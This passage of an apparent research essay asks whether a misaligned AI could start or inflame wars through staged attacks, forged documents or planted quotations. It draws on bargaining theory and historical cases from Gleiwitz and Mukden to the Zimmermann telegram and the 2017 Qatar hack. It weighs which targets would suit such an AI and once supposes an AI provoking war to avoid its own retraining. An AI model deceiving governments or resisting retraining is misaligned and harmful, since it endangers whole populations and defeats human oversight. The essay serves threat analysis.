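In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) summarises the argument of Robert Jervis, a scholar of misperception, that wars become more likely when technology and geography make attacking easy and effective. But Fearon argued in his earlier article that if new weapons mainly make total defeat more likely for the loser, cautious governments may find war less attractive.

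Historically, a false warning of attack would have had fewer chances to start a war than this arithmetic suggests. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Even in July 1914, Fearon notes, leaders became concerned about the advantage of striking first only late in the crisis, and they weighed it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Preventive wars, which governments start because they fear a rival will grow stronger, are more common. Together with pre-emptive wars, they make up between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, depending on how one classifies them. Fear of a rival's growing strength therefore appears to have started more wars than fear of an imminent attack.

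### How a faked act feeds a spiral

A false report can raise the risk of war without prompting an immediate attack, by eroding trust. In a spiral, each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression and responds with steps of its own. Jervis made this idea famous, and Andrew Kydd later modelled it as a problem of trust. In Kydd's model, each government either is content with peace or wants to exploit the other, and neither knows which is true of its rival. Each holds back only while it thinks the other is likely enough to be peaceful.

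How confident a government must be that the other side will hold back before it does the same depends on what each outcome is worth. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With those values, restraint is the better choice only if a government thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too.

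Let A start out 80 per cent sure of B. Then saboteurs, apparently B's, blow up the pumping station. A thinks a peaceful neighbour would do such a thing 2 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 30 per cent of the time. By the ordinary rule for revising probabilities, A's trust falls to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.30} \approx 0.21$$

and A mobilises. B knows that it did not blow up the station, so to B the mobilisation looks unprovoked, or else A staged the explosion itself as an excuse. B's trust falls too, B mobilises, and A takes this as confirmation. After that the forger can leave them to it, because every later piece of evidence is genuine.

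In this example, A can also defend itself easily by allowing a 10 per cent chance that some outsider would have faked such an attack whatever B was like. The same explosion then lowers A's trust only to about 0.56, and A keeps its troops at home. The drawback is that A responds more slowly when B really is guilty.

Fearon is sceptical about spirals between a small number of states. He argues that if two governments would both rather hold back and only need to be sure of each other, a conversation should be enough. That is a fair objection if both sides are peaceful and know that peace is best for both. It is weaker if each suspects the other of lying about its motives, and it depends on messages reaching the right person unaltered, which a capable AI might be able to prevent.

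### Clashes that leaders choose to hide

Hostile acts do not always escalate into a wider war. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews by political scientists, describes how the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fight in the air war in Korea. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence soon found out about the Soviet role, but American leaders kept it quiet, and the conflict did not grow into a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

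Carson's *Secret Wars* found that this was not unusual. Major powers almost always detect one another's covert interventions, and they often help to conceal them because both sides want to limit the war. A Lawfare review of the book explains that this collusion is mostly tacit, with each side not mentioning what it knows. Carson thinks leaders do this largely to keep hawkish publics on both sides from demanding a stronger response.

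A staged clash that only a few officials know about is a weak provocation, because leaders can investigate it quietly or pretend it never happened. A provoker would have to make the clash public at once to take that choice away. But publicity also lets journalists, allied governments and the accused examine the forgery, and any of them may find a flaw in it.

Carson studied 16 interventions in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and his explanation fits both the outcome and the process in 12 of them. John Schuessler, a reviewer, points out that major powers could accept losing such conflicts. Leaders who were willing to overlook the deaths of pilots over Korea might not overlook an attack on their own capital. Reiter, another reviewer, warns that governments that want secrecy often conceal or destroy records, so historians may be missing cases of either kind.

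### Leaders who gain from fighting

The examples so far treat each country as a single decision-maker. In a real country, the people who decide on war do not bear most of its costs, and they may lose something by making peace. In the first example, suppose that after a public outrage, A's president expects to lose office if he settles, which he counts as a loss of 0.30. Peace must now give him at least $0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80$ of the river, and B offers no more than 0.75. The outrage has left no settlement that both prefer to war, without changing anyone's estimate of who would win. As with a change in beliefs, the loss must exceed the sum of the two sides' costs of war to have this effect. If the president expected to lose only 0.20, B would still offer settlements that he prefers to war.

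Powell describes a related case in which a country's ruling faction expects a victory to keep it in power. The faction may fight even if the country as a whole would do better to settle, because it prefers a large share of what remains after a war to a small share of what peace would have preserved.

A pretext works differently, since it helps a leader who already prefers war but faces opposition at home. Japanese officers blew up a piece of railway near Mukden in 1931, and their army, which already wanted Manchuria, used the explosion as its reason for invading. A pretext can still cause a war if opposition at home is all that holds the leader back. A misaligned system seeking an easy target would look for such a leader, which would take a good knowledge of domestic politics but little skill in forging military secrets.

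### Why civil wars are easier to provoke and inflame

Commitments are weakest inside a failing state. Countries that make peace normally keep their armies, but rebels usually have to disarm and then depend on the goodwill of the government they were fighting. A faked massacre of disarmed fighters would seem to confirm their fear that the government will attack once they give up their weapons. The 2006 bombing of the Samarra shrine in Iraq showed that one attack on a sacred place can inflame a country already close to civil war, although how much of the later violence it caused is disputed. Goldstein cites research that ethnic conflict turns violent when a group comes to fear for its existence.

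Civil wars also last longer than wars between states. Powell reports that of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. After a few years of civil war, each side usually understands the other's strength and tactics quite well, so ignorance no longer explains why they keep fighting. False reports about who was winning would therefore do little to prolong such a war. Faked breaches of a ceasefire would do more harm, because the obstacle to peace is that neither side can rely on the other's promises.

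### Objections to the rational model

Leaders do not decide on war by calculation alone. They get angry, flatter themselves and listen to people who agree with them. Fearon accepts that irrationality and domestic politics matter, but argues that we cannot tell how much without first knowing what rational governments would do. He also suspects that the limits of human reasoning explain more disagreements about military strength than secret information does. The model can include anger as a benefit from punishing the other side. A leader who valued revenge at more than 0.25 of the river would fight, but no one can measure in advance how much a leader values revenge. Outrages may cause wars mainly through anger, and if so, the calculation about the pumping station understates the risk.

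Another objection is that secrecy, bluffing and unenforceable promises are always present between states, while war is rare. Fearon concedes this too. His account explains how bargaining can fail, but predicting when it will fail takes further facts, such as the size of a power shift or the costs of fighting. Predicting whether a provocation will cause a war likewise depends on how close two governments are to having no acceptable deal. Nobody can look up whether that distance is 0.05 or 0.25, so a forger may spend months on a lie that is too small to cause a war.

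Powell objects to explaining war only by what governments don't know about each other. In models that do this, fully informed governments would always settle. He thinks this gives a strange reading of 1939, when Britain fought after growing more certain of what Hitler wanted. Some pairs of governments would fight even if both knew the truth. A provocation between them may only bring forward a war that was coming anyway, but that would still help an AI trying to avoid a scheduled retraining.

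### How AI could narrow the range

Goldstein writes about wars between AI systems and humanity, but much of his argument also applies to rival states with AI in their armed forces. Analysts find it hard to estimate the chance of winning a war from an AI system's test scores, new weapons have no record in battle, and bluffs work better when nobody is sure of the facts. Two governments can therefore more easily hold very different beliefs about who would win, and forged evidence can more easily push those beliefs further apart.

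Power may also shift faster, because AI abilities sometimes improve in jumps, and AI systems that help to build their successors could speed this up. Goldstein notes that rational governments may be able to bargain their way through a gradual change in power, but that sudden changes are dangerous. A country that fell far enough behind might expect that it would soon be unable to retaliate against its rival, which would then have no reason to keep its promises. It might decide to fight while it still could. Forged evidence that a rival laboratory was three months from such a lead would be the most persuasive form of the lie about decline, because a software breakthrough leaves much less for spies and satellites to observe than missiles or shipyards do.

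Goldstein proposes better measurement of what AI systems can do and limits on how fast they improve. Between states, either would also make this forgery harder, because a government that could inspect its rival's laboratories could check the report against what it found there. But a country that shows its rival enough to be believed may also show it what to copy or where to strike, which is the difficulty Japan faced in 1904.

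## Weighing the record of staged attacks

The bargaining model describes what a provocation would have to change before two governments fought. History helps to show how often provocations have changed it, but only if we separate incidents that caused a decision to fight from pretexts for a decision already made. The most famous staged attacks were pretexts, so they are almost no evidence about $W$, the chance that governments fight when they otherwise would not have.

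### Excuses for wars already decided on

On the evening of 31 August 1939, a few SS men seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, so that a Polish speaker could broadcast a call to strike down Germans. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, described it in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trial. PHDN, a French website that rebuts Holocaust denial, reproduces the transcript. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the SS security service, told Naujocks that the foreign press and German propaganda needed "actual proof" of Polish attacks. Heydrich also said he expected Germany to attack Poland within days. Naujocks then waited in Gleiwitz for his code word while the invasion, which Hitler had first set for 26 August, was delayed by almost a week.

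Hitler had made up his mind much earlier. According to *Die Ansprache Hitlers vor den Oberbefehlshabern (22. August 1939)*, an edition of one of his speeches from the archive German History in Documents and Images, he told his generals on 23 May that an invasion was now unavoidable and that the quarrel over Danzig and the Polish Corridor was only a pretext. In notes of the August speech, also on PHDN, he promises them "a propagandist cause for starting the war" and adds that it need not be plausible.

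The staged attack at Gleiwitz was not very plausible. Britain and France declared war on Germany two days after the invasion, and when Hitler addressed the Reichstag on 1 September, he complained of Polish border attacks in general without naming Gleiwitz. At a nearby customs post, according to HistoryNet, the SS dressed six concentration camp inmates in Polish uniforms, shot them and left the bodies as evidence of a Polish attack. The details came out in 1945, largely from Naujocks, who was explaining his own part in a murder, but the dates that matter most here do not depend on his account.

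The Soviet Union did much the same to Finland three months later. On 26 November 1939, shells fell on the Soviet border village of Mainila, and Moscow announced that Finnish guns had killed four of its soldiers. The Finns replied that their artillery was too far back to reach the village and offered a joint inquiry. Moscow instead renounced the two countries' non-aggression pact and invaded on 30 November. The Soviet military had been planning the invasion since the summer, and talks about territory had broken down two weeks before the shelling. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December. After the Soviet collapse, a Russian historian searched the papers of the regiment involved and found no record of the supposed losses.

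Neither fake fooled the government it accused, but the attackers only needed a story to tell their own soldiers and citizens, who had few other sources of news. An outsider trying to make two governments fight would have to deceive the governments themselves, which would be much harder.

### Officers who forced their government's hand

The Japanese army and government wanted different things at Mukden, the Manchurian city now called Shenyang. On 18 September 1931 a Japanese lieutenant, Suemori Kawamoto, set off a small charge beside a Japanese-owned railway. It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded the line, blamed Chinese soldiers and had taken the city by the next day. Two of its staff officers, Seishirō Itagaki and Kanji Ishiwara, had prepared the whole operation, with the explosion as a pretext.

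The cabinet in Tokyo had not decided on war. It said it wanted to keep the fighting from spreading, but the army kept advancing and newspapers praised it. The ministers could not call the troops back and eventually approved what the army had done. In the cabinet's case, the incident and the advance together did cause the war.

The same army had tried something similar three years earlier and failed. On 4 June 1928 Colonel Daisaku Kōmoto killed Zhang Zuolin, the warlord who ruled Manchuria, by blowing up his train, and tried to blame Chinese Nationalists. He hoped the disorder would bring the army in. His superiors did not send the troops out, and Zhang's son took over and made terms with the Nationalists by the end of the year. The 1931 plot succeeded even though its bomb barely damaged a rail, mostly because regiments stood ready to march. By then the economic depression had also made Japanese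 politics more receptive.

China appealed to the League, which sent a five-member commission under a British peer, the Earl of Lytton. In its October 1932 report, the commission concluded that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, although it allowed that officers on the spot might have thought so. The commissioners upheld Chinese sovereignty over Manchuria and refused to recognise Manchukuo, the state that Japan had set up there. The League's assembly adopted the report, and Japan left the League. The verdict was sound, but it came after thirteen months and gave China nothing back, because Japanese troops by then held the territory and stayed until 1945. Proof that the officers had staged the explosion came only after the war, when some of the participants talked.

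### An outsider's plot and a general's proposal

The closest historical match to the river story is an Israeli operation in Egypt in 1954, the Lavon affair. Britain was about to agree to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal, and Israeli military intelligence wanted them to stay, as a check on Egypt. Egyptian Jews it had recruited left small firebombs in an Alexandria post office and in American libraries in Alexandria and Cairo. The plan was that Egyptian extremists would be blamed and the British would decide the country was too unstable to leave.

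On 23 July a device caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema. Police arrested him and soon caught most of the network. On 27 July Britain and Egypt agreed on the outline of the withdrawal anyway. Egypt hanged two of the agents. Pinhas Lavon, Israel's defence minister, resigned in 1955, still denying that he had given the order. Israel did not publicly honour the surviving agents until 2005.

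This plot only had to persuade one government to leave its troops where they were. It failed because a man was caught carrying a bomb. An AI with no human accomplices would not face the risk of their arrest, but it would also have nobody to carry the bomb. Even without the arrest, the plot might have failed, because a few fires in libraries were unlikely to overturn a withdrawal that Britain wanted in order to save money.

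In March 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed Operation Northwoods, a set of pretexts for invading Cuba that included faked attacks on the American base at Guantánamo Bay and the faked shooting-down of an airliner. A few days later President Kennedy told their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, that he was not considering the use of American forces against Cuba, and nothing came of the plan. The Joint Chiefs wanted a war at least as much as Ishiwara did, but they asked permission first. (In 1964 a false report of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, not a staged attack, gave President Johnson a reason to widen the Vietnam War.) The public learned of Northwoods only in 1997, from a board that was releasing records about Kennedy's assassination, and other such proposals may still be undiscovered in government files.

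### The Russian apartment bombings of 1999

In September 1999 bombs destroyed blocks of flats in Buynaksk, Moscow and Volgodonsk and killed about 300 people. People still dispute who planted them. By the start of October Russian ground troops were in Chechnya. The approval rating of Vladimir Putin, prime minister since August, rose from around 30 per cent to nearly 80 by the end of the year.

The Russian authorities say that two Arab commanders based in Chechnya, Khattab and Abu Umar, organised the attacks after Russia drove their fighters out of neighbouring Dagestan. Russian courts convicted several men from the North Caucasus of carrying them out. The rival account is that Russia's security service, the FSB, planted the bombs to win support for a war and for Putin. Its supporters rely mainly on an episode in the city of Ryazan on 22 September, when residents found sacks and a detonator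 in their basement and the local police at first identified an explosive. Two days later the FSB's director announced that the sacks held sugar and that his service had left them there as an exercise.

Parliament declined to investigate, and an unofficial commission could not get the files. Two of the commission's members died in 2003, one shot outside his home. People who accept the official account answer that secrecy and bungling were normal for the FSB, and that militants from Chechnya had attacked Russian civilians before. No independent inquiry has settled the matter.

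The timing of the decision is somewhat clearer. Sergei Stepashin, Putin's predecessor as prime minister, said in early 2000 that the government had been planning since March 1999 to occupy northern Chechnya, and would have done so without the bombings. If he was right, the bombs made the war larger and more popular but did not cause it, whoever planted them.

### Armed groups that want the state to hit back

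Carter points out in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* (2012) that states almost always have far greater resources than the groups that fight them. A weak group may therefore gain more from the reaction its attack draws than from the damage it does. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), treat provocation as one of five strategies, all of which work by changing people's beliefs. The others are wearing an enemy down, intimidating a population, wrecking peace talks and outdoing rival groups.

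Kydd and Walter use "provoke" to mean goading a government into violence that harms the group's own people. If the government could have hit only the attackers but chose to hit everyone, moderates among those people see evidence that it does not care about them, and the extremists' case looks better. Kydd and Walter's example is the Basque separatist group ETA, whose attacks drew years of repression from Madrid and turned many Basques against the government even if they did not condone the attacks.

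The strategy works only against a government of "middling" brutality. A government willing to commit genocide will destroy the people the group claims to represent, and one that keeps strictly to the law will not overreact. Democracies may be more vulnerable than dictatorships, because voters want to see something done and cannot see the most precise methods, such as infiltrating a cell or sharing intelligence.

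The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the best evidence that a group without an army can draw a great power into war. Osama bin Laden boasted in 2004 that it had been "easy for us to provoke this administration". Kydd and Walter agree that the United States was ripe for provocation, and cite findings that the invasion of Iraq helped al-Qaeda to recruit and raise money. They also note that the Bush administration wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein before the attacks, so the attacks were partly a pretext for that war. The attacks did cause the war in Afghanistan, but there the United States had correctly identified the attacker and went after its hosts. A hidden outsider, by contrast, would have to steer the retaliation for its own attack towards somebody innocent.

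Kydd and Walter chose their cases to illustrate the logic and did not count the provocations that governments ignored. They describe their analysis as only a beginning.

### Samarra

On 22 February 2006 bombers blew the golden dome off the al-Askari mosque in Samarra, one of the holiest Shia shrines in Iraq. The explosion killed nobody. American and Iraqi officials blamed al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, had written two years earlier that attacks on Shias would drag them into a sectarian war and so rouse the Sunnis. Over the following days, Shia militias attacked Sunni mosques and killed Sunnis in Baghdad. The Iraqi government estimated that fewer than 400 people died in that first wave, while morgue workers gave journalists a figure of more than 1,300. In counts drawn mainly from press reports, monthly civilian deaths had passed 3,000 by July, about double the January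 figure.

The American government saw the bombing as the moment when the nature of the violence changed. Others think that a sectarian war was already growing. Militia members had entered the Interior Ministry's police in large numbers during 2005, and that November American soldiers found a secret prison in Baghdad full of abused detainees, most of them Sunni. Monthly deaths were already somewhat higher in January 2006 than a year before. They kept rising for months after the bombing, whereas a burst of anger would probably have faded. The bombing seems to have sped up a war whose fighters were already organised, although we can't know what would have happened without it.

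Zarqawi's group had already tried to provoke Shia reprisals. A car bomb outside the shrine in Najaf killed around a hundred people in August 2003, including a leading Shia ayatollah, and bombs killed well over a hundred pilgrims in Karbala and Baghdad in March 2004. These attacks were far deadlier than the Samarra bombing, yet no comparable wave of reprisals followed, partly because senior Shia clergy told people to hold back. By 2006 the militias were stronger and fewer people were listening to the clergy.

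The war went badly for the people who had tried to start it. Sunnis lost much of Baghdad, and many Sunni tribes turned on al-Qaeda. Such losses would not deter a misaligned AI with no side in the fighting, so in that respect it would be more dangerous than Zarqawi was.

### Attacks on peace talks

Kydd and Walter call attacks meant to stop a settlement "spoiling." Each side in a negotiation worries that the other will break its word, and after a bombing it cannot tell whether the other side's moderates were unable or unwilling to stop the bomber. Their earlier paper, *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), finds that extremists are most likely to succeed when the side they attack thinks those moderates are strong.

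Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a government is 70 per cent confident that the moderates are sincere. If they are strong, an attack gets through 10 per cent of the time when they are sincere and 50 per cent of the time when they are not. After one attack the government's confidence falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.10}{0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.50} \approx 0.32$$

If the moderates are weak, attacks succeed almost as often when they want to stop them as when they don't, say 45 per cent of the time against 55. An attack then lowers confidence in the moderates only to about 0.66, because people expected one either way.

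Their main evidence is the peace process between Israel and the Palestinians in the 1990s. Hamas set off four bombs in the weeks after the first Oslo agreement of 1993, killing three Israelis, and the two sides carried on with the talks. In 1994 only 35 per cent of Israelis thought Yasser Arafat's organisation could control terrorism even after taking over Gaza and Jericho, and new attacks again failed to stop an agreement. Then in January 1996 Arafat won 88 per cent of the vote in the first Palestinian election. When Hamas began a new bombing campaign that February, Israelis concluded that he could have prevented it. Support for the talks fell sharply, and in May the Labour government lost to Benjamin Netanyahu, who slowed the peace process.

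That fits the theory well, but several other things had changed by 1996. The bombings were much deadlier, Israel had just assassinated Hamas's chief bomb-maker, and a Jewish extremist had murdered the prime minister who began the talks. Revenge or Hamas's competition with Arafat for leadership of the Palestinians might also explain the timing of the attacks. Kydd and Walter also cite the seizure of American hostages in Tehran in 1979, which came three days after Iran's prime minister shook hands with the American national security adviser. But the hostage-takers had another grievance, since the United States had just admitted the deposed Shah.

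Spoilers can come from either side. According to the Washington Institute, the book *Negotiating under Fire* (2008) draws on interviews with some 75 negotiators, mediators and other experts, and one of its cases is a Jewish extremist's attack on Muslim worshippers in Hebron in 1994. The Palestinians suspended talks after the attack and returned to them within weeks.

Ten Hamas attacks between July and October 1998 did not prevent the next agreement, signed at Wye River. That agreement made each Israeli withdrawal conditional on Palestinian security measures, which the CIA was to monitor. Israelis therefore had a better way to judge Arafat than by whether an attack had occurred. Kydd and Walter recommend outside monitoring for this reason, and it should also work against a hidden third party if nobody can forge the monitors' reports.

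### Attacks that led to no war

On 12 December 1937 Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat Panay on the Yangtze, killing three people and wounding dozens. The ship had large American flags painted on its awnings, and a newsreel cameraman on board filmed the attack. Japan apologised, called it a mistake and paid about 2.2 million dollars. President Roosevelt asked the cameraman to cut the footage that showed the planes flying close enough to see the flags. Instead of demanding war, many Americans wanted the right to vote on any future one. The next month the House of Representatives voted 209 to 188 against taking up a proposal for such referendums.

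The South Korean warship Cheonan sank on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea and four other countries concluded in May that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it, which North Korea denied. South Korea cut off most trade with the North and took the case to the United Nations, but did not retaliate by force. That November, North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people. South Korea fired back, and the exchange ended the same day.

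The record is less reassuring for India and Pakistan, two nuclear powers. Attacks by small groups can clearly start fighting between them, and the threshold has dropped. After gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, India did not attack. After a suicide bombing killed 40 Indian police in Kashmir in 2019, it bombed a site inside Pakistan. After gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Kashmir in April 2025, the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft before agreeing to stop. Pakistan denied any part in the 2025 attack. But the groups concerned have real ties to Pakistan, so India already had a suspect it found credible.

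### What an outsider without an army could expect

In none of these cases did an outsider without forces or followers make two governments at peace fight a war that they would otherwise have avoided. That includes Sarajevo, which many people would cite as a counterexample. In June 1914 a few young men with weapons from Serbian officers murdered Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, and a world war began within six weeks. But Austria's chief of staff had been urging war against Serbia for years, and the archduke had been one of the people restraining him. The Austrians were also broadly right about where the weapons came from, so nobody had to invent a link to Serbia.

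Lists of staged attacks exaggerate how often such attacks work, because historians mostly look for incidents that preceded wars. Suppose a list contains eight staged attacks that were followed by wars, three of which actually caused the war. The success rate is 3 in 8 if those eight were the only attacks ever staged, but 1 in 50 if there were 150. Nobody knows the total, and failures like Kōmoto's are on record mainly because the victim was famous or the culprits were careless.

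The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because historians would record a perfectly successful third-party provocation as an ordinary attack by the country that took the blame. The evidence against the plotters at Gleiwitz, Mainila and Mukden came mostly from archives and witnesses that became available when their governments fell or lost a war. Governments that survive keep their secrets longer. The absence of known successes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though if there were many hidden ones, historians would have to be badly wrong about many well-documented disputes.

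Human plotters may have more to lose than an AI, so their record probably understates how often an AI would try to stage an attack. But human plotters tend to have people on the spot, whereas an AI working through computers would have to hire or deceive some. Governments also learn from earlier plots. In February 2022, American officials accused Russia of planning a staged video before any such video had appeared.

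An outsider is most likely to succeed where armed people are already waiting for a reason to fight, as in Iraq in 2006, or where negotiators are looking for signs of bad faith. There it would be inflaming a conflict more than provoking one. To start a war between two calm governments, it would have to achieve by deception what the Kwantung Army achieved with troops, and keep up the deception until both sides committed their own forces.

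## Weighing the record of forged documents and planted statements

A forged document or planted quotation, unlike a staged attack, doesn't require anyone to be physically present, so it would suit a misaligned system that works only through computers. Two of the five cases here came just before wars, and in both the message was largely or wholly genuine. The other three were outright fabrications, and they preceded an angry tweet, an election and a blockade.

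### The Ems dispatch, 1870

In July 1870 France and Prussia were quarrelling over the Spanish throne, which Spain's government had offered to Prince Leopold, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia. By 12 July Leopold's father had withdrawn him as a candidate under French pressure. The French foreign minister, the Duc de Gramont, also wanted a guarantee. On 13 July his ambassador, Count Benedetti, stopped the king on the promenade at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise that no member of his family would ever be a candidate again.

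The king refused. Later that day he heard from Leopold's father and sent an adjutant to tell Benedetti that the withdrawal was confirmed and that the king had nothing further to say. The king's official Heinrich Abeken telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, and told him he could publish it. *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)*, from German History in Documents and Images, prints both this telegram and Bismarck's press version. Bismarck cut the king's remark that he was still waiting for news and the confirmation that later arrived. In Abeken's telegram the king has nothing to add because the matter is settled, while in Bismarck's version he hears a demand, refuses to see the ambassador again and has nothing further to say to him.

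Bismarck claimed in his memoirs that he had only struck words out. This doesn't quite match the surviving texts, because his version opens with a new clause saying that Spain had already officially told France of the withdrawal, which makes the French demand look more excessive. Becker (2008), in *The Franco-Prussian Conflict of 1870*, notes that nobody has found the original telegram in the Prussian archives.

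Bismarck also chose carefully how to release the text. In *Bismarck Remembers the Evening the Ems Dispatch was Edited (July 13, 1870)*, a passage from his memoirs reprinted by German History in Documents and Images, he tells two generals over dinner that he will send the edited dispatch to the newspapers and every Prussian embassy, and that it will act as "a red rag upon the Gallic bull". He wanted France to attack first. The editors advise reading the memoirs with some skepticism.

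French newspapers printed the text on 14 July. A news agency had left the word *Adjutant* untranslated. In German it meant a high-ranking aide, but French readers took it for a non-commissioned officer, so the king seemed to have insulted the ambassador twice. According to Real Time History's *Glory & Defeat Week 1* (2021), the French ministers were divided that day but accepted Napoleon III's proposal for an international conference. Then Empress Eugénie and the war minister pressed him to drop it, and he mobilised the army. Parliament voted money for the war the next day, and France declared war on 19 July.

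Historians disagree about Bismarck's intentions. Becker thinks he set out to make France start a war, while Eberhard Kolb and David Wetzel think his aims for the Spanish candidacy were peaceful. Radax (2011), in *Die Kraft des Taktischen*, argues that the candidacy's collapse left Bismarck facing a humiliation of his own making, and that he hit back to avoid it. None of them treats the dispatch as what started the quarrel. Wawro (2004), in *The Franco-Prussian War*, says the war might as easily have come in 1867, 1868 or 1869, and that by 1870 both Napoleon III and Bismarck hoped a war would solve their troubles at home.

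The dispatch probably made it harder for the French government to back down without disgrace, like the president in the bargaining example who would lose office if he settled. It also made France look like the attacker, which helped bring the south German states into the war on Prussia's side.

### The Zinoviev letter, 1924

On 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election, newspapers across the country published a letter that seemed to come from Grigory Zinoviev, who ran Soviet efforts to encourage communism abroad. It urged British Communists to mobilise "sympathetic forces" in the Labour Party, whose first government, a minority under Ramsay MacDonald, was seeking re-election. The Daily Mail announced a "great Bolshevik plot to paralyse the British Army and Navy", according to the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*.

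The letter had reached British intelligence on 8 October, and on the 24th the Foreign Office sent the Soviet representative in London a note of protest, which made the letter look official. *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*, the Foreign Office's history of the affair, reprints both the letter and the note. The Mail sold nearly two million copies a day. According to PoliticsHome, its editor gave the text to his competitors the day before he printed it because he cared more about hurting Labour than about the scoop.

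The Soviet representative called the letter "an impudent forgery". Zinoviev's denial reached the Trades Union Congress on 26 October, three days before the vote, but few people who feared the Bolsheviks would believe him.

The Conservatives won 412 seats and Labour fell by 40 to 151, but the votes make the forgery look less successful than the seats do. Alistair Lexden (2024), a Conservative peer and historian, points out that Labour took 33 per cent and gained a million votes on the previous election. The Liberals collapsed, losing 118 seats as their share of the vote fell from about 30 per cent to about 18. The letter cannot explain the whole collapse, because the Liberals had put up more than a hundred fewer candidates than the year before and nominations had closed before it came out.

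Lexden thinks the letter helped to drive nervous Liberals to the Conservatives. Gill Bennett, then the Foreign Office's chief historian, worked from British and Soviet files and, The Independent reported, believed that Russian émigrés opposed to the Bolsheviks had forged it. According to British Online Archives, she thinks Labour would probably have lost anyway. Parliament had already voted against MacDonald's government, which is why there was an election. MacDonald was furious about the letter but, Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* notes, did not blame it for his defeat. The new government dropped the treaties Labour had negotiated with Moscow, but the Conservatives had opposed them before anyone had seen the letter.

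### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, telegraphed an offer for the Mexican government. Germany was about to let its submarines sink any ship trading with its enemies, and he expected this to bring the United States into the war. If it did, Mexico was to attack the United States, and Germany would help it recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The plan had some basis. 1914-1918-online describes secret talks between Germany and Mexico in 1916, in which the Mexican side had at some point suggested an action against the United States.

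British codebreakers read the telegram, but Britain badly wanted American help, which gave it an obvious motive to forge one. To hide how they had got the text, the British used a second copy, which the Germans had sent on to Mexico in an older code, and gave it to American officials on 24 February. According to *Zimmermann Telegram*, an account on an American intelligence website, some of those officials were suspicious. They could check the message against a coded copy in the telegraph company's files. Constituting America's *Germany Admits to Authoring the Zimmermann Telegram* describes how American embassy officials decoded the message and confirmed it before it went to the White House.

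On 1 March virtually every American newspaper carried the story, according to a review of Thomas Boghardt's book on the affair (The Washington Times, 2012). The American government had agreed to pretend that its own intelligence service had intercepted the message. Some newspapers that opposed entering the war dismissed it as a British fake. On 3 March Zimmermann ended the argument by telling a press conference, "I cannot deny it. It is true." A denial might have prolonged the argument for weeks, and people at the time were astonished that he did not try one.

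German submarines had sunk several American ships by the time the United States declared war on 6 April. The Western Front Association's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013), another review of Boghardt's book, calls the telegram the trigger for American entry, not its cause.

### The emir's false quotations, 2017

On 24 May 2017 the website of Qatar's state news agency published remarks by the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani. He appeared to praise Hamas, call Iran a "great Islamic power" and, The New Arab reported, claim good relations with Israel. Hackers had planted the remarks. The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites* repeats the Qatari government's claim that it sent alerts within 45 minutes. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and transport ties with Qatar and accused it of supporting terrorism. Gulf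 Times' *UAE arranged for hacking of Qatar govt sites* notes that Gulf states had rejected the explanation that the remarks were fake.

In July the Washington Post, citing unnamed American intelligence officials, reported that the UAE had arranged the hack. The American officials said that senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan on 23 May, but they did not know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid somebody else. The UAE denied any role, according to the Associated Press' *UAE behind hacking of Qatari media*. Outsiders cannot settle the question on anonymous testimony.

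The blockading governments had older complaints against Qatar. Three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors for much of 2014 over its support for Islamist groups, and in 2017 they demanded that it close the broadcaster Al Jazeera. If the UAE did plant the remarks, at least one of the four governments was not deceived. It is harder to tell how far the others were deceived, but any that wanted to believe Qatar would have had time to check in the twelve days before they acted. The blockade lasted until January 2021 without any fighting.

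### A nuclear warning over a fake story, 2016

On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News ran a story in which the "Israeli Defense Minister" threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops into Syria. The story was a poor fake. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out that its first paragraph contradicted its headline and that the minister it named, Moshe Ya'alon, no longer held the job.

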